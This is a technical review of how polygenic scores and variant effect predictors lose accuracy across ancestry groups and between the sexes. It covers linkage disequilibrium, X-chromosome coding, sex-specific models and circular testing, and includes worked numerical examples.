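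A score trained on a large European sample sometimes predicts better than one trained on a small sample of the matching ancestry. In *Genetic diversity fuels gene discovery for tobacco and alcohol use* (2022), European-trained scores predicted better than ancestry-matched scores in every group and for every trait, although the test included only 525 East Asians. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) reports the opposite result for height in people of African ancestry. In that group, a score made from 453 variants found in people of African ancestry explained 8.5% of the variation, while a score made from 9,863 variants found in Europeans explained 5.9% to 7.0%.

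Adding the missing variants also improves prediction more for some traits than for others. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* compared scores from European studies with scores from more diverse studies. In people of African ancestry, the more diverse studies improved accuracy most for haemoglobin concentration and white blood cell count, which depend partly on variants with large effects that are more common in African populations.

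### Effect sizes

The same allele may have a larger effect in one population than in another because other genes or the environment change how it acts. If the causal effects in two populations have a correlation of ρ, accuracy in the second is multiplied by roughly ρ². Martin, Kanai and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between Europeans and East Asians for schizophrenia, which would reduce accuracy by only 4%. Their own estimate for height, from British and Japanese data, was 0.69, which would reduce accuracy by about half.

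*Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that causal effects are highly correlated across ancestries. Different biology is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy gap in general, though it may still matter for particular traits.

Direct comparisons of GWAS results can exaggerate differences in effect size between populations. A marker's estimated effect varies with LD, and estimates from small samples are noisy. An allele that appears to raise a trait in one population and lower it in another may have the same true effect in both. Simulations with known effects can help distinguish a real difference from one caused by too little data.

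### Environment and measurement

Polygenic scores tend to transfer worst for traits that depend heavily on social conditions. Alemu and colleagues tested European-trained scores in UK Biobank. For blood biomarkers, relative accuracy was 65% in South Asians, 62% in East Asians and 36% in people of African ancestry. For cognition and education, it was 43%, 15% and 12%, respectively. Differences in schooling, language and income could all contribute, but this comparison cannot separate their effects.

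A score can also include environmental effects. If an allele is more common in families that can afford better food, a standard GWAS may attribute the effect of the food to the allele, and the link between the allele and food may not exist in another population. A family-based GWAS largely avoids this by comparing relatives, among whom chance determines who inherits which allele. Alemu and colleagues found that this approach raised the relative accuracy of a body mass index score in people of African ancestry from 5% to 34%. That improvement may not be typical. For 19 of the 24 traits they tested, the family-based scores had no clearly detectable accuracy in that group, probably because their discovery samples were much smaller.

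Differences in how biobanks recruit people and measure traits can look like differences between ancestries. BioBank Japan recruits hospital patients, while UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average. When Martin, Kanai and colleagues compared the two using equal sample sizes, scores tended to predict body and blood measurements better in UK Biobank and diseases better in BioBank Japan. They think the scores did better where the traits were recorded more precisely.

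The DNA data can also vary in quality. Most studies measure only some variants and fill in the rest from a reference panel, a process called imputation. If the panel contains few people from a group, the imputed values for that group are more likely to be wrong. *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* (Krieger, 2026) lists imputation quality among the causes of lost accuracy.

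Ancestry can affect accuracy more than these factors do. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* compared people of African ancestry in the United Kingdom and Uganda, who live in very different environments. Ancestry differences within Africa affected accuracy more than the other differences between the two cohorts did.

### How much each cause contributes

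Wang, Guo and colleagues developed a model in 2020 that predicts how much accuracy a score should lose. In simplified form, it is:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (heritability in new population / heritability in discovery population) × (factor for LD and allele frequency)

Researchers usually set ρ to 1, because they don't know the true causal effects. They can then calculate how much of the observed loss LD and allele frequency would explain by themselves:

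share explained = (1 − predicted relative accuracy) / (1 − observed relative accuracy)

For the admixed American group in All of Us, Saunders and colleagues predicted an average relative accuracy of 64.9% and observed 36.0%. The predicted loss of 35.1% is about 55% of the observed loss of 64.0%, and this is the share explained. The table's figure differs slightly because it averages the shares for the five traits.

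| Source | Traits | African | East Asian | South Asian | Admixed American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | Body mass index, type 2 diabetes and similar traits | 70–80% | – | – | – |
| Alemu and colleagues | 32 to 41, depending on the group | 83% | 33% | 25% | – |
| Saunders and colleagues | Five substance-use traits (two for East Asians) | 84% | 67% | – | 56% |

Differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD) and allele frequency appear to explain most of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry. Other causes may matter more in South Asians and, for most traits, in East Asians. Saunders and colleagues' higher estimate of the share explained by LD and allele frequency in East Asians comes from only two traits.

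Factors that explain most of the loss in accuracy can still predict the remaining accuracy poorly. For the African group in All of Us, LD and allele frequency predicted a relative accuracy of 19.3%. The observed figure was 3.8%, about a fifth of the prediction, even though 84% of the loss counts as explained by the two factors.

The shares are also approximate, because researchers rarely know the causal variants and instead treat any variant close to a marker and in strong LD with it as a possible cause. For LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, Alemu and colleagues obtained a share well above 100%, which means the score lost less accuracy than the model predicted. Accounting for differences in heritability did not resolve this, but it did bring the share for height in the same group close to 100%.

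### Genetic distance and individual errors

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic distance also predicts how inaccurate a score will be for an individual. They ran GWAS of 15 traits in 336,923 White British participants in UK Biobank, then calculated scores for 69,500 other participants. They measured group accuracy by sorting these people into 250 bins of 278 by genetic distance and calculating how much of the trait's variation the score explained in each bin, beyond age, sex and other covariates. They measured individual accuracy by the squared difference between each person's predicted and actual trait values, after adjusting for covariates.

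For height, group-level accuracy fell steadily with genetic distance, as earlier work had found, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors. The Townsend Deprivation Index, a measure of material deprivation, explained between 0.02% and 0.53%, depending on the trait, and for most traits more than genetic distance did. Errors grew with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits, and the four exceptions were all related to white blood cells.

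The pattern differed between traits. Individual accuracy for weight and body fat percentage was highest at intermediate distances from the discovery sample, while group accuracy for white blood cell traits fell almost to zero even a short distance away. In *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026), European-trained scores also lost much more accuracy for height than for cholesterol, and almost none for HDL cholesterol in South Asians.

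To investigate the white blood cell result, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated the markers' effects again in people relatively close to the discovery sample. The effect reversed direction for 31.7% of the lymphocyte count markers, compared with 9.6% of the markers for triglycerides, a trait of similar heritability. Chance would reverse some weak effects because the new sample was much smaller, but it does not easily explain such a large difference between the traits. The markers with the largest estimated effects on lymphocyte count also became more variable with distance from the discovery sample, so the score varied more between people as its weights became less reliable.

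The researchers hypothesize that natural selection on the immune system has varied with time and place, so the variants affecting these traits have changed quickly. They used a fairly simple scoring method, and multi-ancestry methods might produce a different pattern.

The results for diseases depended on the measure. For asthma, precision and recall (sensitivity) changed similarly with distance. For type 2 diabetes, precision stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances while recall rose. Each bin had only about 22 diabetes cases on average, so the evidence comes from the trend across many bins.

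Higher recall does not necessarily mean that the diabetes score worked better in distant groups. Wang, Lin and colleagues flagged anyone whose score was above the 75th percentile of the discovery sample. If average scores are higher in another group, this cut-off flags more than a quarter of its members. These invented numbers show what can happen:

| | Near the discovery sample | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
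| People with the disease | 5% | 7.5% |
| People flagged | 25% | 60% |
| Recall | 40% | 64% |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 60% |

In the distant group, the model flags 64% of people with the disease and 60% of those without it, so it barely distinguishes between them. Recall has risen because the model flags more people, and precision has held up because the disease is more common. A tester would need to check the false-positive rate or the AUC to notice the problem.

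### Why group and individual results can disagree

R² falls when environmental causes of a trait vary more, and it can fall when genetic variation is smaller. In the allele frequency example, R² fell from 10% to 2.5%, so the score became less useful for telling people apart. Its average squared error stayed the same, however, because the trait variance it could not predict was 90 units in both populations.

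For triglycerides, lymphocyte count and white blood cell count, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that group-level accuracy was near zero at large genetic distances from the discovery sample, while individual errors became smaller. This may be because the traits vary less in the more distant groups. A tester who reports R² should therefore also report each group's trait variance, score variance and average squared error.

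It may seem that the 0.51% figure for height makes genetic distance unimportant, but a large gap between groups can produce a figure just as small. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1 in two groups of equal size, and a score has an R² of 0.20 in one and 0.05 in the other. The average squared errors are 0.80 and 0.95. Individual errors vary much more than this, because some people happen to be close to their prediction and others far from it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the squared errors have a variance of 2 × 0.80² = 1.28 in the first group and 2 × 0.95² = 1.81 in the second, or about 1.54 on average. The share of the variation in squared errors that group membership explains is:

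(0.15/2)² / [1.54 + (0.15/2)²] ≈ 0.4%

Although R² differs fourfold between the two groups, group membership explains less than half a percent of the variation in individual errors. A doctor therefore cannot use genetic distance to tell how wrong a particular patient's score is. But a screening programme that uses the score for thousands of people would identify high-risk people less well in the group with the lower R².

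The small percentages for deprivation could also occur alongside substantial gaps between groups. However, larger squared errors among deprived people do not prove that genetic effects differ, because the trait may simply vary more among them.

### Distance from other discovery samples

Most studies measure distance only from a European discovery sample, so they can't show whether scores trained on other groups lose accuracy in the same way. Saunders and colleagues used separate discovery samples of European, African, admixed American and East Asian ancestry. They tested each sample's score across 20 bins of distance from that sample.

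The accuracy of scores for whether a person had ever smoked regularly fell with distance from each of the four discovery samples. The correlation between distance and accuracy ranged from −0.96 for the European sample to −0.33 for the African one. These correlations are much stronger than the individual-level results in UK Biobank. One reason is that each bin averages the results of more than 10,000 people, which removes most of the individual variation.

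Accuracy also fell within the European group. The European-trained smoking score explained 12.7% of the variation among the tenth of Europeans closest to the discovery sample and 8.7% among the most distant tenth. Accuracy was negatively correlated with distance from the European sample in 14 of the 17 combinations of trait and ancestry group.

The African-trained score had a discovery sample of 119,589 people, compared with 2,669,029 for the European score, so its weights were much less precise. A score that predicts poorly even in people with ancestry similar to its discovery sample's has little accuracy to lose, so the weaker trend for the African-trained score does not show that it transfers better.

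## Testing for differences between the sexes

A polygenic score can predict better in one sex than in the other even among people of similar ancestry. Linkage disequilibrium (LD) and allele frequency differ little in such a group, so four other causes are more plausible, and a tester can check each with a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The discovery sample has more people, or more cases, of one sex | Scores trained on equal numbers of women and men |
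| The model leaves out the X chromosome | The same score with and without X-chromosome variants |
| Variants have different effects in women and men | Effect sizes from separate GWAS of women and men |
| Doctors diagnose the sexes differently, or the disease is more common in one | Results with a stricter disease definition and with separate disease rates |

### Why studies leave out the X chromosome

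The X chromosome has more than 150 million DNA letters, about 5% of the genome, and over 800 genes that code for proteins. Only 33% of the GWAS published in 2010 and 2011 tested variants on it, according to a survey cited by Bellavance, Wang and Gagliano Taliun (2024) in *Eight quick tips for including chromosome X in genome-wide association studies*. In the latest count they give, only 25% of the 136 publications that submitted results to the GWAS Catalog in 2021 reported results for the X chromosome. *Genetic correlations of alcohol consumption and alcohol use disorder* reports that 3% of public GWAS results include the Y chromosome.

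A researcher who worked on the 2021 count told Spencer, an editor at the *American Journal of Human Genetics*, that analysis of the X chromosome "has gotten worse". The evidence for a decline is weak, because the two counts sampled studies differently and the later one has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But most studies clearly left the chromosome out in both periods. Cook, Boulais-Richard and colleagues (*geneXplore*, July 2026) still described its exclusion as routine.

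The main difficulty is that men usually have one X chromosome and women have two. Early in a female embryo's development, each cell silences one of its two copies at random. About half of a woman's cells therefore use the copy from her mother, and the rest use the copy from her father. This process, X inactivation, is incomplete. *A systematic review of analytical methods used in genetic association analysis* (Keur, Ricaño-Ponce and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 15% of X-linked genes escape it fully and another 10% to a varying degree. Short stretches at both ends of the chromosome, the pseudoautosomal regions, have counterparts on the Y chromosome, so men carry two copies of them.

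Data for the X chromosome are also often poorer. Genotyping arrays, the chips that read selected variants, used to have relatively few markers on it. A man's single copy also gives a weaker signal than a woman's two, which complicates genotyping. This leaves less data for imputation.

These problems may not fully explain why GWAS find so little on the X chromosome. In *Why does the X chromosome lag behind autosomes in GWAS findings?*, Gorlov and Amos (2023) report that significant variants are six times sparser on the X chromosome than on the autosomes (the 22 pairs of chromosomes other than X and Y). Differences in array coverage and failed readings did not explain the shortage, which also appeared in studies of women only. If only a quarter to a third of studies test the X chromosome, exclusion alone could make its findings three to four times sparser. The chromosome may also have fewer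 common variants that affect the traits researchers study.

Studies designed for the X chromosome often repeat the ancestry imbalance. Step, Leal and colleagues (2025), in *X chromosome-wide association studies in neurological disorders*, counted 23 such studies. Ten were on neurological disorders, and only two of those ten included people of non-European ancestry.

### Coding variants on the X chromosome

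A GWAS program represents each person's genotype as a number. For a man with one copy of an allele on the X chromosome, the right number depends on whether women's cells silence one of their two copies of the gene.

| Assumption | Codes for women | Codes for men |
|---|---|---|
| Random inactivation | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Escape from inactivation | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Skewed inactivation | 0, γ or 2 | 0 or 2 |

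Under random inactivation, a man with the allele resembles a woman with two copies of it, because every active X chromosome in their cells carries it. Under escape, both of a woman's copies of the gene are active, so a man with the allele resembles a woman with one copy of the allele. Under skewed inactivation, a woman's cells silence one copy of the gene more often than the other, and the program estimates γ, a number between 0 and 2, from the data.

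The assumption also affects how much of a trait's variation a variant explains. If the allele has frequency p and each unit of the code shifts the trait by β, the variance it contributes is:

women: 2p(1 − p)β²

men, coded 0 or 2: 4p(1 − p)β²

men, coded 0 or 1: p(1 − p)β²

A variant in a silenced X-chromosome gene contributes twice as much variance in men as in women, and a variant in a gene that escapes silencing contributes half as much. Leaving out the X chromosome can therefore reduce accuracy more for men or more for women, depending on the genes involved.

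Tukiainen, Pirinen and colleagues (2014), in *Chromosome X-Wide Association Study Identifies Loci for Fasting Insulin and Height*, found a variant near *ITM2A*, a gene involved in cartilage development, whose estimated effect on height differed between the sexes. In about 24,500 Finns and Swedes, with men coded as 0 or 2, the effect was 0.093 standard deviations per unit in women and 0.036 in men. A man's single allele counts as two units, so it adds 0.072 standard deviations, fairly close to the effect of one allele in a woman. This fits earlier evidence that *ITM2A* escapes inactivation in most women.

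The estimate for both sexes together was 0.054. A score with this weight would add 0.108 for a man with the allele, which is 50% too much, and 0.054 per copy for a woman, which is about 40% too little.

For most traits, however, the X chromosome can explain only a small part of a gap between the sexes. Tukiainen and colleagues estimated that it accounts for an average of 2.6% of the genetic variance across 12 traits, which covered body measurements, blood and blood pressure. For height, it accounted for 1.4% of all variation, compared with 52% for the autosomes. *Biobank-based genetic characterization of neurodegenerative diseases and idiopathic normal pressure hydrocephalus* likewise describes X-linked effects on Alzheimer's risk as modest. It also notes that one large study reported an association near the gene *SLC9A7*, while another with some of the same participants did not.

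A correct analysis starts with quality checks designed for the X chromosome. Researchers separate the pseudoautosomal regions, compare the rate of missing readings between women and men, and discard readings that show two different alleles in a man elsewhere on the chromosome. They can then run the GWAS separately in each sex, combine the results, and test whether the effects differ:

Z = (β in women − β in men) / √(SE in women² + SE in men²)

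SE is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in each estimate. For the *ITM2A* variant, Z is (0.093 − 0.036)/√(0.014² + 0.010²), or about 3.3, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for a single test. Comparing p-values cannot replace this test, because a variant may pass the significance threshold in women and narrowly miss it in men even if its effect is almost the same in both.

Bellavance and colleagues report that GCTA codes men as 0 or 2 by default, while several other programs treat the X chromosome like an autosome unless the user chooses a model. A polygenic score must use the same coding as the GWAS, or the X chromosome will count for half or double what it should in men. Because the true state of inactivation is often unknown, Bellavance and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one model. Cook and colleagues offer such results for 1,944 traits in a public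 browser.

### How published scores perform in women and men

The largest comparison so far covers only the autosomes. In *Widespread and Biologically Driven Sex Disparities in Polygenic Risk Prediction*, Fahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 3,263 scores for 145 traits from the PGS Catalog, a public collection of polygenic scores, and tested them in 409,440 UK Biobank participants. For each score, they measured how much the trait, or the odds of the disease, rose with the score in women and in men, then compared the two using the Z test above.

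They also combined all the scores for each trait into one. They used a quarter of the participants to choose the weights and another quarter to compare the sexes.

| | Diseases | Quantitative traits |
|---|---|---|
| Scores tested | 1,295 | 1,968 |
| Scores that predicted better in women | 193 | 728 |
| Scores that predicted better in men | 341 | 713 |
| Traits tested with a combined score | 64 | 81 |
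| Traits with a significant sex difference | 15 (23%) | 43 (53%) |
| R² between the performance ratio and the sex ratio of the discovery sample | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Reported association between the performance gap and the heritability gap | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Scores for hypothyroidism and type 1 diabetes predicted better in women, while those for coronary artery disease, atrial fibrillation and inguinal hernia predicted better in men. Tests of disease scores are more likely to miss a real difference between the sexes, because a disease may have only a few thousand cases, whereas everyone with a cholesterol reading contributes to a test of a cholesterol score. The lower percentage for diseases therefore does not necessarily mean that their scores are fairer.

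For diseases, scores tended to work better in women when the discovery sample had a higher proportion of women. The published R² and p-value imply that this result comes from only about 22 diseases, probably because many scores lack a published count of women and men. The effect was also small. If the regression used untransformed ratios, going from equal numbers of women and men to twice as many women would raise the ratio of the scores' performance in women to their performance in men by about 0.065. The sex ratio of the sample may also partly reflect the disease, since a disease that is more common in women supplies more female cases.

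To check whether the scoring method mattered, the researchers used seven methods to build new scores for the 58 traits with a sex difference. They reported an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This is the reliability of the average of all seven methods, and the reliability of a single method is about 0.65. All seven started from the same GWAS of women and men together. The result suggests that switching between these methods would not remove most gaps, but the comparison did not include methods that give the sexes different weights.

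The gaps in performance closely followed gaps in heritability, but the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain. The abstract reports 0.81 for diseases and 0.58 for quantitative traits as R² values, while the results section reports them as Pearson correlations. The results section is probably right, since it names the statistic alongside its p-values. If the figures are correlations, heritability gaps account for 66% of the variation in performance gaps for diseases and 34% for quantitative traits. The comparison also included only traits with a significant performance gap, and leaving out traits with small gaps tends to strengthen a correlation.

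All the participants were of European ancestry, so the results cannot show how well the scores work in women of African or Asian ancestry, or whether sex gaps have the same size and direction in people of those ancestries.

### Heritability and disease rates

Fahed and colleagues conclude that the gaps are largely biological. Higher heritability in one sex does not prove this, because heritability also falls where non-genetic influences vary more. For example, Hu, Lupton and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling sex differences in the genetic architecture of anxiety*, estimated the heritability of anxiety at 0.12 in women and 0.10 in men. Genetic variance was higher in men than in women, but other variance was higher by a larger proportion.

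The heritability estimate for a disease also depends on how common the disease is. Geneticists usually convert heritability to the liability scale, which assumes that people develop a disease when their continuous, unobserved risk crosses a threshold. Hu and colleagues found significantly higher heritability in women when they assumed that anxiety disorders affect 30% of women and 15% of men. When they assumed the same rate for both sexes, the estimate was higher in men, but not significantly. Fahed and colleagues also used separate disease rates for women and men in this conversion, so errors in those rates could create or hide a difference in heritability.

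A doctor who uses a score to estimate a patient's risk needs separate disease rates for women and men, even if the score ranks people equally well in both. A score made only from autosomal variants, which sons and daughters inherit alike, has almost the same distribution in women and men, so a single cut-off flags about the same share of each. However, the risk among those flagged can differ by sex. Suppose a disease affects 8% of men and 4% of women, and people in the top tenth of scores have twice the average risk for their sex. The risk in that top tenth is then 16% for men and 8% for women.

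### Differences in diagnosis

Doctors may also recognize a disease more readily in one sex. Boys and men receive three to four times as many autism diagnoses as girls and women. Step and colleagues write that part of this difference may come from underdiagnosis of autistic women, who are often better at masking their traits. They also suspect that higher diagnosis rates in men explain why studies of Lewy body dementia include too few women.

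Sollie, Akingbuwa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies in *Sex Differences in the role of Additive Genetic Variants in Autism*. They concluded that there is strong evidence that, among autistic people without intellectual disability, women have higher average polygenic scores than men. Women may need a greater genetic predisposition before autistic traits appear. Alternatively, women with milder traits may go undiagnosed, which would raise the average score among women who are diagnosed. Comparing the scores of diagnosed people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

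Only one of the 21 studies compared how well a score predicted an autism diagnosis in each sex, and it found no significant difference. Two others estimated heritability by sex and reached opposite conclusions. To find out whether diagnosis causes a gap, a tester could assess everyone in a sample with the same interview, whether or not they have a diagnosis, and recalculate the results. The interview would have to work equally well for women and men.

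### Where genetic effects differ

For most traits, the same variants have similar effects in women and men. Geneticists measure this similarity with the genetic correlation, which is 1 if the effects are perfectly correlated. Hu and colleagues estimated it at 0.90 for anxiety. By the ρ² rule for differences in effect size between populations, a score trained only on women would lose about 19% of its accuracy in men because of the differences in effects.

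The genetic correlation between the sexes can be high across the genome but low in particular regions. *Local genetic sex differences in quantitative traits* (Uffelmann, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2025) divided the autosomes into 2,495 regions and compared the sexes in each region for 157 traits, using UK Biobank participants of British ancestry. The vast majority of regions showed no significant difference, but about 150 of the traits had at least one region that did. For body mass index, the genetic correlation was 0.93 across the genome but −0.12 in one region on chromosome 11. For testosterone, it was about zero across the genome but strongly positive in some regions and strongly negative in others.

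Whether a genetic effect differs between the sexes can also depend on the units. An effect in standard deviations equals the effect in the trait's original units divided by the trait's standard deviation in that sex. The variance of sex hormone-binding globulin, a protein that carries hormones in the blood, is 3.6 times as large in women as in men. Around the gene *JMJD1C*, Uffelmann and colleagues found no significant sex difference in the original units but a large one in standard deviations. The region explained 1.1% of the variance in men and 0.3% in women. A score that gave each variant the same weight in both sexes would have the right weights in this region, but its R² would be lower in women.

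The choice of units may also have affected the comparison of published scores. Fahed and colleagues describe standardizing the scores but not the traits. If the traits stayed in their original units, a score would appear to work better in the sex in which the trait varies more. In Uffelmann and colleagues' data, the variance was about 30 times higher in men for testosterone and 36 times higher in women for oestradiol. Both hormones were among the traits with the largest sex differences in Fahed and colleagues' results, and each difference was in the direction that the units alone would produce. Testers should therefore not compare the sexes by regression slope alone.

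### One model or two

If effects differ, developers can train separate models for women and men, but each model then learns from only about half of the people. Suppose the sexes are equally numerous, a variant's true effects differ by d, and the estimate from everyone has a standard error of s. A single weight falls halfway between the true effects, so it is wrong by d/2 in each sex. Separate weights avoid this error but have twice the variance:

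expected squared error with one weight = d²/4 + s²

expected squared error with separate weights = 2s²

Separate weights for each sex are more accurate only if the difference between the sexes is more than twice the standard error. The *ITM2A* variant easily passes this test, with a difference of 0.057 and a standard error of 0.008. Most variants in a polygenic score have much smaller effects, and the sex differences in those effects are usually smaller still.

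Separate models for each sex improved prediction of testosterone even though each model had only half the training data, according to earlier work cited in *GeneSIS* (Tanigawa and Kellis, 2026).

The evidence for a sex difference is weaker for anxiety. Hu and colleagues had 85,042 female and 36,732 male cases, and the score trained on women predicted best in both sexes. They then cut the female sample to the size of the male sample and tested the scores again in an Australian population sample. The table gives the share of variation in lifetime anxiety that each score explained.

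| Score trained on | Tested in women | Tested in men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Men | 0.64% | 1.2% |

The difference was barely significant among women (p = 0.044) and not significant among men. If men needed their own model, the score trained on men should have done better in men, but it didn't. In a separate sample of people with depression, the two equal-sized scores performed about the same.

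Models of gene activity give a similar result. In *Evaluation of Sex-Aware PrediXcan Models for Predicting Gene Expression*, Mahoney, Janve and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict a gene's activity from nearby variants, using blood samples from 195 women and 371 men in GTEx. They trained one set of models on everyone and a separate set for each sex. For 2,352 genes, a sex-specific model fitted the training data better than the shared one.

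Most of these improvements did not replicate in new people. The researchers could test 1,772 of the sex-specific models in 349 people from the 1000 Genomes Project. Only 15% of these models both predicted gene activity and did better than the shared model, and the improvement was statistically significant for just eight genes. Mahoney and colleagues recommend shared models for the vast majority of autosomal genes. The test was limited because the new samples came from laboratory-grown white blood cells instead of whole blood, and the models left out the X chromosome, where sex differences in gene activity are most common.

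A third option is to train one model on everyone and let it add a sex-specific adjustment where the data support one. Tanigawa and Kellis did this for 99 traits in UK Biobank. In simplified form, their model is:

prediction = covariates + Σ βⱼgⱼ + m × Σ γⱼgⱼ

Here gⱼ is the number of copies of allele j, and m is 1 for men and 0 for women. The effect of an allele is βⱼ in women and βⱼ + γⱼ in men. The training method sets most of the γ values to zero, so it estimates the effects that the sexes share from the full sample.

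On validation data, this model predicted better than an ordinary one for 7 of the 99 traits in White British participants and for 20 in participants of African ancestry. For hip circumference, R² rose from 0.018 to 0.067 in the African group and stayed at 0.107 in the White British group.

The gain in the African group needs a further check because people of African ancestry made up only 1.5% of the training data. R² included the contribution of sex itself, and the average difference in hip size between women and men may vary by ancestry. The male-only terms could capture that difference through alleles that are more common in African populations. R² for the whole group would then rise even if the model were no better at predicting differences among women or among men. Calculating R² separately for women and men of African ancestry would show whether this happened.

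Tests for sex differences need enough people of each sex. In *Sex-specific genetic effects on susceptibility to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, the test set for ordinary and sex-specific scores had 93 women and 372 men with the disease. If a score had the same sensitivity in both sexes, the margin of error for that sensitivity would be twice as large for women as for men.

### Sex labels in gene expression data

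Missing labels also make it hard to test models of gene activity by sex. The collection refine.bio holds about 450,000 human samples from public studies of gene activity. Of those measured with microarrays, an older technology for recording gene activity, 71% have no sex label.

Software that infers sex from the activity of genes on the X and Y chromosomes agrees with the recorded sex for more than 90% of human samples. It labels 52% of the human samples female, but many individual studies are unbalanced, with 26% including only female samples and 19% only male ones. A tester should therefore compare a model's errors on female and male samples within studies that include both, so that differences in tissue or laboratory are not mistaken for sex differences. The mouse samples, which matter for models trained on both species, are 62.5% male.

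Recorded sex labels can also be wrong. In human tissue data, the recorded and inferred sex disagree for about 2% of samples in single-sex studies and 5% in mixed-sex studies. If 5% of the labels are wrong in each of two equal groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as 9, because each group contains some members of the other.

Inferred labels are much less reliable for cell lines, the laboratory-grown cells that supply many of the measurements for sequence-to-function models. Cells from male donors often lose their Y chromosome as they multiply, and the software classifies 38% of samples from male cell lines as female. Testers using cell lines should record the donor's sex and check separately whether the Y chromosome is still there.

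## Testing variant effect predictors and sequence models

Most variant effect predictors score a change in a protein, and the same change gets the same score whoever carries it. They don't use weights estimated in one set of people, as polygenic scores do, so differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD) don't reduce their accuracy in the same way. Ancestry can still matter, because groups differ in which variants they carry and because many predictors were trained on human data that cover some groups much better than others.

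### How ancestry bias could enter a predictor

Laboratories are less likely to have labelled harmless variants from poorly sampled groups, so a predictor that uses ClinVar labels is trained on fewer of them. It may therefore overestimate how harmful similar variants are.

The error could also go the other way. *Challenges and disparities in the application of personalized genomic medicine* (2016) counted a variant as damaging if at least two of 11 predictors classified it that way. Tools trained on clinical databases made a larger share of the damaging calls among variants with an existing disease annotation, and other tools made a larger share among variants without one. Most newly discovered causal variants specific to African populations will have no annotation at first, so tools trained on clinical databases may be more likely to miss them.

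Allele frequency can bias a predictor even if it isn't an input, because some predictors are trained with common variants as examples of harmless ones. Bulloni and colleagues note that users also often filter variants by their highest frequency in any population, which helps only if the database covers the population where the variant is common.

Circular testing can make a predictor look better than it is. In variant-level circularity, the test includes variants from the training data. In gene-level circularity, it includes different variants from the genes in the training data, so a predictor can do well just by learning that variants in certain genes are usually harmful. Laboratories also consult predictors when they classify variants, so a ClinVar label may partly reflect an earlier prediction.

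Circularity, or testing a predictor on variants it was trained on, can create a false accuracy gap between ancestry groups. Suppose a predictor is right on 98% of the variants it saw in training and 85% of new ones, in every group. If half of the European test variants but only a tenth of the African ones were in the training data, its accuracy would appear to be 91.5% for Europeans and 86.3% for Africans. With the training variants removed from the test, it would be 85% for both.

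Circularity appears to affect published rankings. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, ranked predictors on clinical labels and, separately, on laboratory measurements of variant effects. The two rankings agreed closely for tools that had not trained on clinical labels. Some clinically trained tools ranked much higher on the clinical test, probably because their training data included some of the same variants or genes.

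| Main training data | Examples | How ancestry could affect the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical labels | REVEL, VEST4, MutPred2 | Laboratories have classified fewer variants from some groups |
| Human allele frequencies, with other data | AlphaMissense, BayesDel | Variants from small groups can look rarer than they are |
| Protein sequences from many species | EVE, ESM-1b, PROVEAN | No direct route |
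| Laboratory measurements of variants | FuncVEP | No direct route |

ClinVar can still affect how laboratories use the tools with no direct route, through the clinical cut-offs.

Leaving out clinical labels does not necessarily make a predictor less accurate. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) tested FuncVEP on 3,400 disease-causing and 113 benign new mutations from studies of developmental disorders. FuncVEP's versions had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78, and the best other tool, popEVE, had 0.79. With so few benign variants, these differences are too small to rank the tools.

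### Studies that found a gap

*Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors* (Pathak, Bora and colleagues, 2024) compared predictors across 14 ancestry groups. According to Bulloni and colleagues, clinically trained tools overpredicted harm in non-European populations, while tools that use no human population data were robust. Hoffing and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly, as a difference in score distributions between groups.

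A higher average score in one group is an error only if that group's variants are no more harmful than the other group's. Score distributions alone cannot establish this, because they don't show which variants cause disease. But if clinically trained tools and other tools score the same variants, and only the clinically trained tools' scores differ between groups, the variants don't fully explain the difference. The training data are a plausible cause, but clinically trained tools might also respond more strongly to something else that differs between groups, such as allele frequency.

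Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines*, measured errors directly by testing 54 tools on rare variants from 50 Black South African men and 50 men of European ancestry, almost all Australian. All 100 had prostate cancer, nearly always in an aggressive form. The study compared the tools' predictions with two sets of labels, one from ClinVar and one from InterVar, a program that automatically applies 18 of the criteria in the American guidelines for classifying variants.

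| African / European | ClinVar labels | InterVar labels | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful variants | 39 / 99 | 135 / 146 | 158 / 202 |
| Harmless variants | 15,272 / 21,356 | 32,922 / 93,003 | 41,045 / 103,886 |
| Average sensitivity of the tools | 77% / 74% | 66% / 71% | 68% / 70% |
| p-value for the difference in sensitivity | 0.063 | 0.00001 | 0.026 |
| Average Matthews correlation | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.17 |

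The tools found a smaller share of the harmful African variants with InterVar's labels and a slightly larger share with ClinVar's, although the ClinVar difference was not significant.

The p-value of 0.00001 overstates the evidence for a gap. It was apparently calculated as if the 54 tools were independent observations, but they all scored the same variants and many use the same information. With 135 harmful variants in one group and 146 in the other, the difference in sensitivity for any single tool has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so another sample of variants could easily show no gap or one in the opposite direction. With ClinVar's labels, the margin is about 16 points. InterVar's labels may also be partly circular, since the guidelines it applies count computational predictions as evidence.

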